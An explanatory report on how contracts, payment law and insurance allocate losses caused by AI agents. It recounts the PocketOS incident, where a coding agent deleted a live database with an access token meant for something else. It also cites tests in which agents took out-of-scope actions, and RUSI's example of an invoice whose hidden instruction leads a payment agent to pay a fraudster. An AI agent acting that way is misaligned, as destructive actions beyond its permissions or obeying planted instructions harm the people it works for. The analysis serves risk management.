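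Customers also indemnify vendors, sometimes more broadly. OpenAI's customers must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to the applications they build with its models. If the refund agent's vendor had built the agent on an OpenAI model and the caterer sued OpenAI, the vendor would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, with no cap on the amount. The caterer could still collect from OpenAI, but OpenAI would seek repayment from the vendor, which may be a far smaller company.

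Railway's customers must cover claims that result from their own negligence. Business customers of Anthropic and Anysphere have a narrower obligation, mainly covering claims about the data they supply or their misuse of the product. Individuals on Anthropic's consumer terms have the broadest obligation, because they must indemnify the company for any loss related to their use of Claude, including Claude's actions.

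### A $2 million loss and a $60,000 cap

Suppose a firm pays a vendor $60,000 a year for an agent, and the agent corrupts the firm's billing records, which costs the firm $2 million. No indemnity applies because nobody has made an intellectual property claim. Even if the firm proves that the vendor was entirely at fault, a liability cap of one year's fees limits what the vendor owes to $60,000. The firm bears at least $1.94 million, or 97% of the loss.

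| Loss | Most the vendor pays | Least the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $40,000 | 0% |
| $200,000 | $60,000 | 70% |
| $2 million | $60,000 | 97% |
| $20 million | $60,000 | 99.7% |

These are the best outcomes for the customer. If the contract excludes all but $15,000 of the $2 million, the vendor owes only $15,000. Legal fees could easily use up what the customer might still win, so many firms would sensibly treat their share of the loss as 100%.

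Vendors have a reasonable case for the cap. A vendor with 1,000 such customers takes in $60 million a year. If one customer in 100 had a $2 million loss each year and the vendor had to cover it, the vendor would pay $20 million a year and have to raise every customer's fee by a third. Customers with good backups would be paying for the losses of those without any. A customer can often prevent the loss more cheaply than the vendor can, by keeping copies, limiting the agent's access or reviewing its riskiest actions. Bearing 97% of the loss gives the customer a strong reason to do so.

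The customer can't improve the vendor's automated reviewer or stop the vendor's model from guessing. A vendor that pays at most 3% of a large loss has little reason under the contract to spend money on either. It may still do so to avoid losing customers, which is probably the stronger incentive for most vendors at the moment.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, the company whose coding agent deleted its live database, sells software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, posted an account of it on X the next day. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported on 30 April that the post had more than 6.8 million views.

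Crane identified the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a retelling by Upsun, a competitor of the database's host, Railway, the agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that held the data. It sent the delete command to Railway using an access token meant for something else. Crane wrote that the command also deleted the volume's backups, and that the agent then produced a "written confession" listing the safety rules it had broken.

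Railway confirmed the main events. In a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the agent found the token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, the broadest of Railway's four kinds of access. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a delete command sent by software took effect immediately and couldn't be undone.

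Other details come mostly from Crane. Abdelwahab doesn't name the coding tool or the model. The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model's explanation of its own mistake can be plausible without matching what happened inside the model.

The two companies also described the backups differently. Crane reported that the agent had deleted them, while Abdelwahab wrote that the command made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Upsun reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in on Sunday evening to recover the data, and Leib reports that both companies say it has been restored. Leib and Upsun both say the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Friday afternoon to Sunday evening is closer to 50 hours, so their figure may only cover the period up to Crane's post on Saturday.

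Railway then extended its 48-hour window for undoing deletions to those made by software, and delayed the deletion of backups as well. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interpreted the blog post as an admission of some culpability. With the new window, PocketOS could probably have restored its database within minutes, even though nobody had approved the agent's command. Railway still has users review the destructive operations its own agent prepares before they take effect.

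### Tracing the PocketOS loss through the contracts

Railway recovered the data, so the remaining harm was a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and the car-rental companies that depend on it. The table shows what PocketOS could have claimed if the published business terms applied. PocketOS may instead have been on the vendors' ordinary online terms, which also limit liability.

| Contract | What PocketOS could recover | Its best argument |
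|---|---|---|
| With Anysphere | Nothing for lost data or revenue; other direct losses up to 12 months' fees | Cursor did not work as documented |
| With Railway | Nothing for lost data, interruption or revenue | Railway was grossly negligent |
| With Anthropic | No contract, if it used the model only through Cursor | Negligence or a defective product |

The claim against Anysphere depends partly on whether Cursor was set to run commands automatically, which isn't clear. If it was, PocketOS had assumed the risk. If a person approved the command, Anysphere would point to that approval. PocketOS would have a better case if Cursor had skipped a prompt promised in its documentation, but the exclusion for lost data would still apply. The version of Cursor's online terms that ConductAtlas records as taking effect on 13 January was probably in force at the time. Under Anysphere's more recent online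 terms, the liability cap is the greater of six months' fees and $100.

PocketOS has a better argument under Railway's contract, because gross negligence would lift the exclusions. PocketOS could argue that Railway knew deletions needed a delay, since it had built one into its website, but left it out of the interface that software uses. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the narrower options obvious. Railway could reply that other companies' automated systems relied on immediate deletion, and that its terms tell customers to keep their own backups. Upsun quotes Cooper as saying that if a customer or its agent logs in and asks for a deletion, "we will honor that request". Railway's conduct looks like ordinary carelessness at most, so the argument would probably fail.

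Anysphere disclaims warranties on behalf of the companies that supply its AI models, including Anthropic, but its liability cap covers only Anysphere and its affiliates. PocketOS could therefore sue Anthropic without being limited by the cap. It would still face the usual obstacles to recovering purely financial loss, unless a court treated the deleted data as damaged property.

The car-rental companies' claims would depend on their own contracts with PocketOS, which may well contain a similar cap. A rental company that couldn't find its reservations that Saturday might be entitled to a small credit on its subscription, while still having to deal with customers who had come to collect a car.

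It isn't clear whether PocketOS sought compensation from anyone. A claim could have stayed private because Railway's *Terms of Service* provide for arbitration, and so did the online terms described in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service*, unless the user opted out within 30 days. Anysphere's business agreement now sends disputes to courts in Texas. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had a copy and chose to help, and the attention Crane's post attracted may have sped up the recovery. If the data had been lost permanently, the contracts would probably have given PocketOS little or nothing.

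### What larger customers can negotiate

A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for different terms, but most negotiated contracts are confidential, so it is hard to tell how often AI vendors agree to accept more of the loss. Vendors adapt their terms for important buyers. Anthropic's US government terms, for example, require federal agencies to comply only with federal law in their data-processing duties, though that change doesn't affect who pays for an agent's mistakes.

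The most familiar request is a higher cap for a named risk, often called a super-cap. Software buyers have long asked for one to cover data breaches, and buyers of agents could ask for one to cover unauthorised or destructive actions. If the firm with the $2 million loss had negotiated a super-cap of $1.2 million, it would have borne 40% of the loss instead of 97%. It would also have needed to remove the exclusion for lost data, because raising the cap doesn't make the vendor liable for losses the contract excludes.

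Vendors have good reason to resist, because one faulty update could make agents fail at many customers in the same week. If 100 of the vendor's 1,000 customers each claimed $1.2 million, it would owe $120 million, twice its annual revenue. A vendor might offer super-caps to a few large customers but could not safely offer them to everyone.

The vendor can also agree to indemnify the customer against outsiders' claims over unauthorised actions, but it can be hard to decide what counts as unauthorised. Most of the out-of-scope actions in the tests by Yang and colleagues broke rules that nobody had stated, so an indemnity that covered only breaches of the agent's instructions would rarely have applied. A customer therefore has to write down the agent's limits, perhaps in a schedule to the contract. The retailer's schedule could forbid the agent to pay any account number that differs from the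 one the customer typed. The vendor would then have to cover the caterer's claim if its software scrambled the digits.

The parties can also agree on which actions need human approval. The retailer's contract might require it for every refund above $500. The vendor would be responsible if its software skipped the prompt, and the retailer would be responsible if it turned the prompt off. This would give the retailer a reason to keep approval, because it would lose the vendor's protection by removing it. But the retailer could satisfy the clause with a clerk who accepts every request without reading it. A better clause would specify what the prompt has to show and how many requests one person may handle in an hour. The contract would also need a limit on total daily refunds, because most of the misdirected refunds were small.

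To enforce an approval clause, the retailer needs records that prove whether the prompt appeared and what the clerk saw. It can ask the vendor to keep full logs, including the automated reviewer's decisions, and to hand over a copy after an incident. The vendor should keep the logs for at least as long as either side can sue. Under Anysphere's terms, for instance, a customer has two years to bring a claim under state law and one year to bring a federal claim. A customer can also ask for the right to audit the vendor to check whether an agreed safeguard still works after an update.

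A firm that pays $60,000 a year may not get any of these concessions. If it does get one, it needs to put it in the document that takes priority when the contract documents conflict. Anysphere's order form takes priority over its standard agreement, so a special cap written there would apply. Railway's standard agreement takes priority over the other documents it incorporates, so a customer would be safer changing the agreement itself.

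### Terms that a court may refuse to enforce

Contract terms that divide losses between a vendor and a customer have no effect on third parties such as the caterer. Some may also be unenforceable between the two, especially if the customer is a consumer.

Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. Suppose the student in Lyon pays $20 a month for the coding agent that deleted the family photos. A cap like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms, the greater of six months' fees and $100, would limit the claim to $120, but a French court could disregard the cap as unfair. The new Product Liability Directive goes further by barring manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person under its rules. Anthropic acknowledges in its consumer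 terms that some jurisdictions don't allow such limits.

British consumers have a similar right. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader whose digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content must repair the damage or compensate the consumer, if reasonable care would have prevented it. A contract term that restricts this right must be fair.

Business customers get less legal help than consumers. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court reject an unreasonable limit on liability in a vendor's standard terms. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), faulty software had cost a council about £1.3 million. The courts found the supplier's £100,000 cap, about 8% of the loss, unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. A customer whose cap covers only 3% of its loss could still lose, however.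 In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a limit of about £100,000 against a claim of roughly £5.5 million, because two experienced businesses with similar bargaining power had negotiated the contract. A small firm that clicked "I agree" without negotiating looks more like the council than like Watford.

However, many British customers may be unable to use this rule, because the vendor's terms also specify which country's law applies. A British business that accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, agrees to Irish law and to arbitration in Dublin.

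American courts generally enforce caps on damages between businesses. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for its American customers, doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to terms that only limit damages. The rule will rarely help customers harmed by agents, because the vendor usually doesn't intend the harm. It wouldn't apply if the vendor's reviewer missed a dangerous command, though it might if the vendor discovered that its agent was wiping customers' databases and left it running.

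## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment

Vendors' terms leave most losses with the customer, but payment rules also apply, and a contract can't override all of them. These rules depend heavily on whether the payer authorised the transaction. Legislators wrote them mainly to deal with customers who make their own purchases and thieves who use somebody else's card. An agent with general permission to spend is more like the customer, so the law usually treats its purchases as authorised. A user who turns off approval therefore tends to bear the loss from a bad purchase, and also loses the chance to reject it beforehand.

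### Which payments count as authorised in the US

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers consumers' debit cards and electronic bank transfers. If a consumer notifies the bank of unauthorised transactions, their loss is usually limited to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). These limits rarely protect consumers from payments made by their own agents. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a consumer who hands over payment credentials is presumed to have authorised the agent's payments, including ones they never intended, until they tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission.

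Some lawyers are less sure, and Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. Consumers could argue that the presumption applies only when they give access to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and that software is neither. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. This weakens the argument, because if software isn't a person, a transfer it initiates may not count as unauthorised. A bank could also argue that the company running the agent is an organisation, and therefore a person. Goodwin's reading seems stronger.

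The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) criticizes Regulation E for giving consumers no right to dispute an agent's purchase of the wrong item. Consumers who order the wrong item themselves with a debit card have no such right either.

Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority can exist when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe that the agent has permission, so a charge by an agent that overspends is probably authorised. However, cardholders can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If they win, the card issuer normally recovers the money from the shop through a chargeback. Goodwin warns that customers who simply dislike what the agent chose have an incentive to call it a delivery problem.

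Businesses have the least protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer must generally bear the loss even if the payment was unauthorised. The furniture retailer's refund agent had permission to use the payment system, so the retailer would have little chance of making its bank cover the $40,000 loss.

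### Banks' own terms

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced new terms on third-party AI agents, effective 24 November 2026. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a clause that treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers sign away the rights it gives them. If a court decided that an agent's payment was unauthorised, the clause shouldn't prevent a refund. The clause could still discourage consumers from asking for a refund, and it would have more legal force against business customers.

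PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. This would put the loss on a company that can improve the agent, but it is one official's view, not a rule.

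Federal regulators have offered little more guidance. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation E, has not directly addressed purchases that go beyond what the consumer wanted. In September 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller named liability as one of the open problems for agent shopping, according to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling chargebacks.

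### Consent in the EU and the UK

EU and UK rules also let a payer consent in advance. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015) and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment. The payer normally bears at most €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record of the card's use does not necessarily prove that the payer consented.

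European customers have another argument if an agent overspends. They can claim a refund of an authorised payment made through the seller, such as a card payment, if they agreed to it without knowing the exact amount and it was more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to claim. The rule suits hotel and car-hire bills, and a standing instruction to an agent looks similar. A bank could reply that the agent set the exact amount when it paid. Customers may not need this refund right, because they can return most online purchases within 14 days for any reason.

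It is harder to decide who bears the loss when the fraud is by bank transfer. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses that a fraudster deceives into sending money. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to use new bank details, and the agent pays.

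The bank can argue that the business authorised the payment by giving the agent permission to pay invoices. It can also argue that the fraud rules don't apply, because they cover the manipulation of "a consumer" and the fraudster manipulated only software. If the owner had read and approved a £900 invoice, the fraudster would have deceived a person, and the owner could probably expect at least £800 back, since banks may deduct up to £100. An owner who turns off approval could therefore lose the refund as well as the chance to spot the fraud.

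### Signed instructions and absent users

Payment companies are trying to settle disputes over consent by recording it before the agent pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with digitally signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. In May 2026, the protocol passed to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online authentication, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol blog's *Agent Payments Protocol*.

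AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to buy. If the user is present, they see the finished basket on a screen that doesn't depend on an AI model and sign for that purchase. If the user will be absent, they sign limits in advance, and the agent later signs for a specific purchase with its own digital key. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* gives the example of a customer who wants to buy limited-edition sneakers for less than €250 the moment they go on sale, and who could miss them if the agent had to wait for approval.

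| | User confirms the purchase | User is absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user signs | The finished basket and its payment | Limits on what the agent may buy and pay |
| Who signs for the final purchase | The user | The agent |
| What the shop and payment companies check | The user's signature | Both signatures, and whether the purchase fits the limits |
| What the record proves | The user saw this purchase | The user agreed to purchases of this kind |

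Ordinary software, not an AI model, must check each purchase and reject any that breaks a limit. This is a strong protection against overspending but a weaker one against a dishonest shop, because the shop is responsible for checking the basket against the user's limits. If the shop is dishonest, the user depends on a limit that the payment companies check, such as a list of approved recipients.

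AP2 does not determine who pays in a dispute. Version 0.2 explains how to verify the signed records but does not cover dispute resolution. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* reports that an earlier version included an illustrative liability table, which separated wrong purchases the user had approved from those the user had not.

The card networks have mostly fitted agents into their existing dispute systems. Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. But TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* reports that the rules hold cardholders responsible for an agent's purchase as though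 they had made it themselves. None of the published evidence categories covers whether the purchase was what the user meant. In advice to banks, Visa says the industry still needs liability frameworks for transactions with no human present.

Mastercard has a programme called Agent Pay, but FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. TinyFish found no reason code for agent errors in Mastercard's chargeback guide of May 2026. A customer would have to file a complaint about an agent's error under a category written for human shoppers.

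American Express plans to bear some of the losses when agents buy the wrong thing. *The next generation of commerce*, from American Express, describes future protection for US credit card customers when a registered agent departs from a purchase instruction they authenticated. Customers must first try to return the goods, and American Express may reject claims where the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" item. The company had not published the full terms when it announced the plan.

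### Contracts that no person reviewed

A customer who can't get a refund from the bank might argue that no contract with the shop exists, because no person agreed to the purchase. This argument will usually fail in the US. Every state except New York has adopted some version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under the act, electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which applies only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

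The uniform act lets individuals undo some mistakes. If a shopper types a quantity of 10 instead of one and the shop's automated system offers no chance to correct it, the shopper can cancel by promptly notifying the shop and returning the goods unused. But the rule covers an individual's own mistake in dealing with someone else's system, so it doesn't readily extend to a mistake by the shopper's AI agent.

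UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. It makes an exception if that person could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. A shop normally doesn't know what limit a customer has given an agent, so the exception would rarely help the customer. The customer would have a better case if the shop's software had received the limit and ignored it.

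### Three bad purchases

Suppose an American shopper tells an agent to buy grey running shoes in size 9 for under $100, gives it a credit card and turns off approval.

The agent first buys a black pair for $90, although the shopper asked for grey. The shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered, so the shopper probably bears the loss. If the shop accepts returns, that loss may be only the return postage. The shopper could try to dispute the charge as goods not accepted, and a small shop might lose money even with the better legal argument. The color is easy to verify, so this is the kind of error that American Express plans to cover.

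The agent then buys a grey pair for $140. According to Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay*, the customer is likely to call such a purchase unauthorised, while the bank and the shop call it valid. The bank and the shop probably have the better argument, because the shop had no reason to suspect a $100 limit. The customer has a reasonable complaint against the agent's provider, because the agent broke a clear instruction. But if the shoes are worth their price, the claim is worth $40 at most, and the provider's terms may well make the customer responsible for the agent's actions.

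The result could change if the payment system itself enforced the limit. Under AP2 or Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, software should reject a $140 payment. If a company responsible for checking the limit let the payment through anyway, the shopper would have a much better argument that this company should pay, but no published rule clearly guarantees that it would have to.

In the last case, the agent pays $80 to a fake shop and no shoes arrive. This is a realistic risk. RUSI reports that in June 2026 a scam-checking service found ChatGPT recommending copycat websites of Russell & Bromley, a shoe brand whose own site had closed. The shopper can dispute the charge for non-delivery, whether a person or an agent placed the order. If the fraudster has disappeared, the shop's bank will probably bear the loss. Any later charges the fraudster makes with the stolen card number would be unauthorised,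 because the shopper never permitted them.

The payment method strongly affects who bears the loss. FBT Gibbons points out that x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets agents pay instantly in stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value) with no right to a chargeback. An agent that can choose how it pays could therefore give up the shopper's best protection.

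| Purchase | Who probably bears the loss | How sure | If the shopper had approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pair for $90 | The shopper, after any return | Fairly sure | The shopper, with less room to argue |
| Right kind of pair for $140 | The shopper, with a possible claim against the agent's provider | Unsure | The shopper, with little claim against the provider |
| Fake shop, paid by credit card | The shop's bank | Fairly sure | The same |
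| Fake shop, paid in stablecoins | The shopper | Very sure | The same |

Approval would have given the shopper a chance to notice the colour or the price, but it would also have helped the agent's provider in a later dispute, as with a clerk's approval of refunds. Goodwin advises providers to require confirmation for unusual shops and amounts, but concedes that making users review a shop's terms before every purchase would make the product less attractive.

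## Which agent losses insurance covers

A firm that can't recover a loss from its vendor or its bank may turn to its insurer, but ordinary business insurance is poorly suited to losses caused by agents. Most policies cover losses from an injury, damaged property, an attacker or a failed service to a client, and the furniture retailer's misdirected refunds involve none of these. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI from policies that previously didn't mention it, while a few specialists sell cover for AI losses.

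### Why a mistake can fall between policies

Liability insurance pays what a firm legally owes to others, and usually the firm's legal costs. First-party insurance pays for the firm's own losses. The caterer's $3,000 would be a liability claim against the retailer, while the $40,000 the retailer wrote off is a first-party loss.

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance. Its Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Neither covers the caterer's lost booking, and they probably don't cover a customer's deleted database either, because the standard American form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property.

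Cyber insurance is a closer fit, since it can pay for business interruption, system recovery, forensic work and legal costs. But according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as an attack on a server or an employee stealing data. The refund agent acted without any break-in, using access that the retailer had given it.

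Claims Journal describes a harder case, in which a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws and the agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. This looks like a hack, but there is no hacker and the company let the agent in. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures. That coverage would give a firm like PocketOS, whose agent deleted its live database, the best chance of a payout.

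Technology errors and omissions insurance (technology E&O) covers purely financial loss when a technology company's product or service fails a customer. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* notes that these policies suit vendors and developers, not the businesses that deploy their tools. If the retailer sued the refund agent's vendor, the vendor's policy might cover the claim, but the vendor's contract with the retailer would still limit what the vendor owed.

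Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) covers claims against a company's managers over how they ran it. The law firm Jones Day (2026) gives the example of claims that a company overstated its AI capabilities. If the retailer's shareholders sued its directors for letting the agent run unattended all weekend, the policy might pay for the directors' defence, but it would not replace the $40,000 or pay the caterer.

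| Policy | What it usually responds to | Misdirected refunds | Deleted live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, damage to physical property, defamation | No | Probably not |
| Cyber | Security failures, data breaches, sometimes system failures | Probably not | Perhaps, with system failure cover |
| Technology E&O | A customer's claim that technology or a service failed | Only a claim against the vendor | Only a claim against the vendor |
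| D&O | Claims against managers | Only a claim against the directors | Only a claim against the directors |
| Crime | Theft and fraud | No | No |

Crime insurance could apply when a fraudster manipulates an agent, as in RUSI's example of the invoice with hidden instructions. But these policies often require that the fraudster deceived an employee, and an AI agent is not an employee.

A policy may pay nothing even for a kind of loss it covers, because the firm normally bears the first part of each claim, called the retention. With a retention of $10,000, the retailer would pay the caterer's $3,000 itself.

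### Silent AI cover

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI. This is known as silent AI cover. The wording neither includes nor excludes AI losses, so when somebody claims, the parties argue about whether the policy covers the loss. *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (Souter, 2026) reports a survey by the broker Gallagher, which found that several lines of insurance were already seeing claims related to AI, but most wordings did not address AI.

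In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in silent cover as of March. They argue that this is bad for both sides, because insurers haven't charged for the risk and customers can't be sure their claims will be paid. They propose explicit AI insurance, which the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells. The co-authors include people from insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI.

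The case for explicit policy wording on AI is stronger for insurers than for their customers. Courts generally interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, so a firm whose policy doesn't mention AI can at least argue that it is covered, without having paid a higher premium. An exclusion makes the policy clearer, but the firm can no longer make that argument.

The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused large losses under policies that neither expressly covered nor excluded cyber risks. The Lloyd's insurance market then required property insurers to do one or the other. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, sees the same pattern developing faster with AI.

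### The exclusions of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, which insurers can add to a policy to change its terms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written its own, much broader exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies.

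| Exclusion | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
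| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | D&O, errors and omissions, fiduciary | Claims involving any use, deployment or development of AI, by anyone |

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", the American association of independent insurance agents, quotes the ISO definition of generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including code. The exclusion forms don't mention AI agents or actions, but a refund agent's language model fits the definition because it creates both the email to the customer and the command that sends the money.

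The exclusions then apply to harm "arising out of" such a system, a phrase that American courts often read broadly. Suppose an agent plans the retailer's delivery routes and a van hits a cyclist. The insurer could argue that the van was on that street only because the agent sent it there. A court would probably reject this argument if the route was safe and the driver was careless. The insurer would have a much better case if the agent had sent a tall van under a low bridge. The exclusions therefore probably apply to some harm caused by an agent's actions, but courts will have to decide how close the connection must be.

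CG 40 47 doesn't affect the misdirected refunds, because general liability insurance never covered that loss. It matters for agents that can cause physical harm. If an agent overheats a home boiler and burns somebody, a firm with the endorsement could lose the general liability cover that would otherwise have paid. Its cyber policy may not help, since Risk & Insurance notes that cyber cover typically excludes bodily injury. The injured person could still sue, but would depend on the firm having enough money to pay.

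Berkley's exclusion clearly includes agents. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", so it could defeat a claim even where the AI belonged to a supplier. It also excludes AI-related claims from the kinds of policy that cover financial loss, so a firm that advises clients could lose more coverage from it than from all three ISO forms.

### How many policies exclude AI

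Several insurers have prepared AI exclusions, but it is unclear how many customers have them in their policies. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers submitted, including forms from Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance, but approval only allows an insurer to use a form. In April, *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026) still described the wording changes as at an early stage. By July, insurers were filing more exclusions, but *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that it might not be clear how widely insurers were using them until policies came up for renewal.

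The boldest claims come from people with a commercial interest in them. A co-founder of Testudo, which offers replacement cover, predicted before the launch that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately. In November, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reported a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, whose company helps insurers assess AI risks. They may be right that the exclusions will spread, but 95% looks too high for the first few months.

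A firm can also lose cover without an AI exclusion being added to its policy. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may instead narrow a definition or revise a standard form. Insurers are changing cyber, technology E&O, D&O and employment policies independently, so a firm could renew all four and find that none covers losses caused by its agent.

### Cyber insurers clarify their cover

Claims Journal reports that many cyber insurers are mostly explaining how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE's policy still covers losses from a conventional cyber incident caused by an AI-related event. Beazley says its customers want AI risks included in broad cyber policies. AXA XL introduced an endorsement for generative AI in October 2024, and Coalition has included AI wording in its basic cyber policy since 2025. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as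 agent risks multiply* reports that CFC is adding AI wording to technology E&O and professional policies as well as cyber.

This helps most when a criminal uses AI or tricks an agent into leaking data, and less when the agent makes an expensive mistake by itself. According to Claims Journal, some insurers may treat a costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent was working as designed. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance specialist Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker".

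The trend isn't uniform even within one company. The trade magazine Rough Notes lists QBE among the insurers that have developed restrictions on AI claims, along with AIG, Berkley, Chubb and Great American. An insurer can cover AI risks in its cyber policies, where it charges for them, and exclude them from a general liability policy that it priced for risks such as falls and fires.

### Policies that name AI

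Affirmative AI cover is insurance that expressly covers specified AI losses. Much of it comes from managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while insurers fund the claims. Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025 with the insurer Chaucer at Lloyd's, and Axis Capital also backs it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the public descriptions of Armilla's policy and its main rivals.

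| Product | Buyer | What leads to a payment | Limits and restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI Liability | Firms that build or use AI | A claim over a model error or an agent failure | Up to $25 million |
| Munich Re aiSure | Mainly AI vendors | The AI performs worse than the vendor guaranteed | A separate limit for each guarantee |
| Testudo AI Liability | Firms that use other companies' generative AI | A claim over financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation, copyright or leaked data | Excludes AI vendors and firms that customise models |
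| HSB AI Liability | Small businesses | An AI liability claim | Not among the products that Leung and colleagues list for hallucinations |
| AIUC AI Liability | Firms that build or use agents | A claim over an agent failure, including false output and leaked data | Up to $50 million; linked to an AIUC-1 audit |

Testudo's policy comes closest to covering the caterer's claim. Big "I" says it covers a third party's financial loss from negligent errors in AI outputs, and a scrambled account number is arguably an output. But the policy pays only if the retailer is liable, and the caterer would struggle to prove that the retailer owed it a duty of care. The insurer might pay for the retailer's lawyers while the caterer got nothing. The policy is also claims-made, meaning it covers only claims that arrive while it is in force. If the caterer sued a year after the retailer cancelled, the retailer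 would be uninsured unless it had bought an extension.

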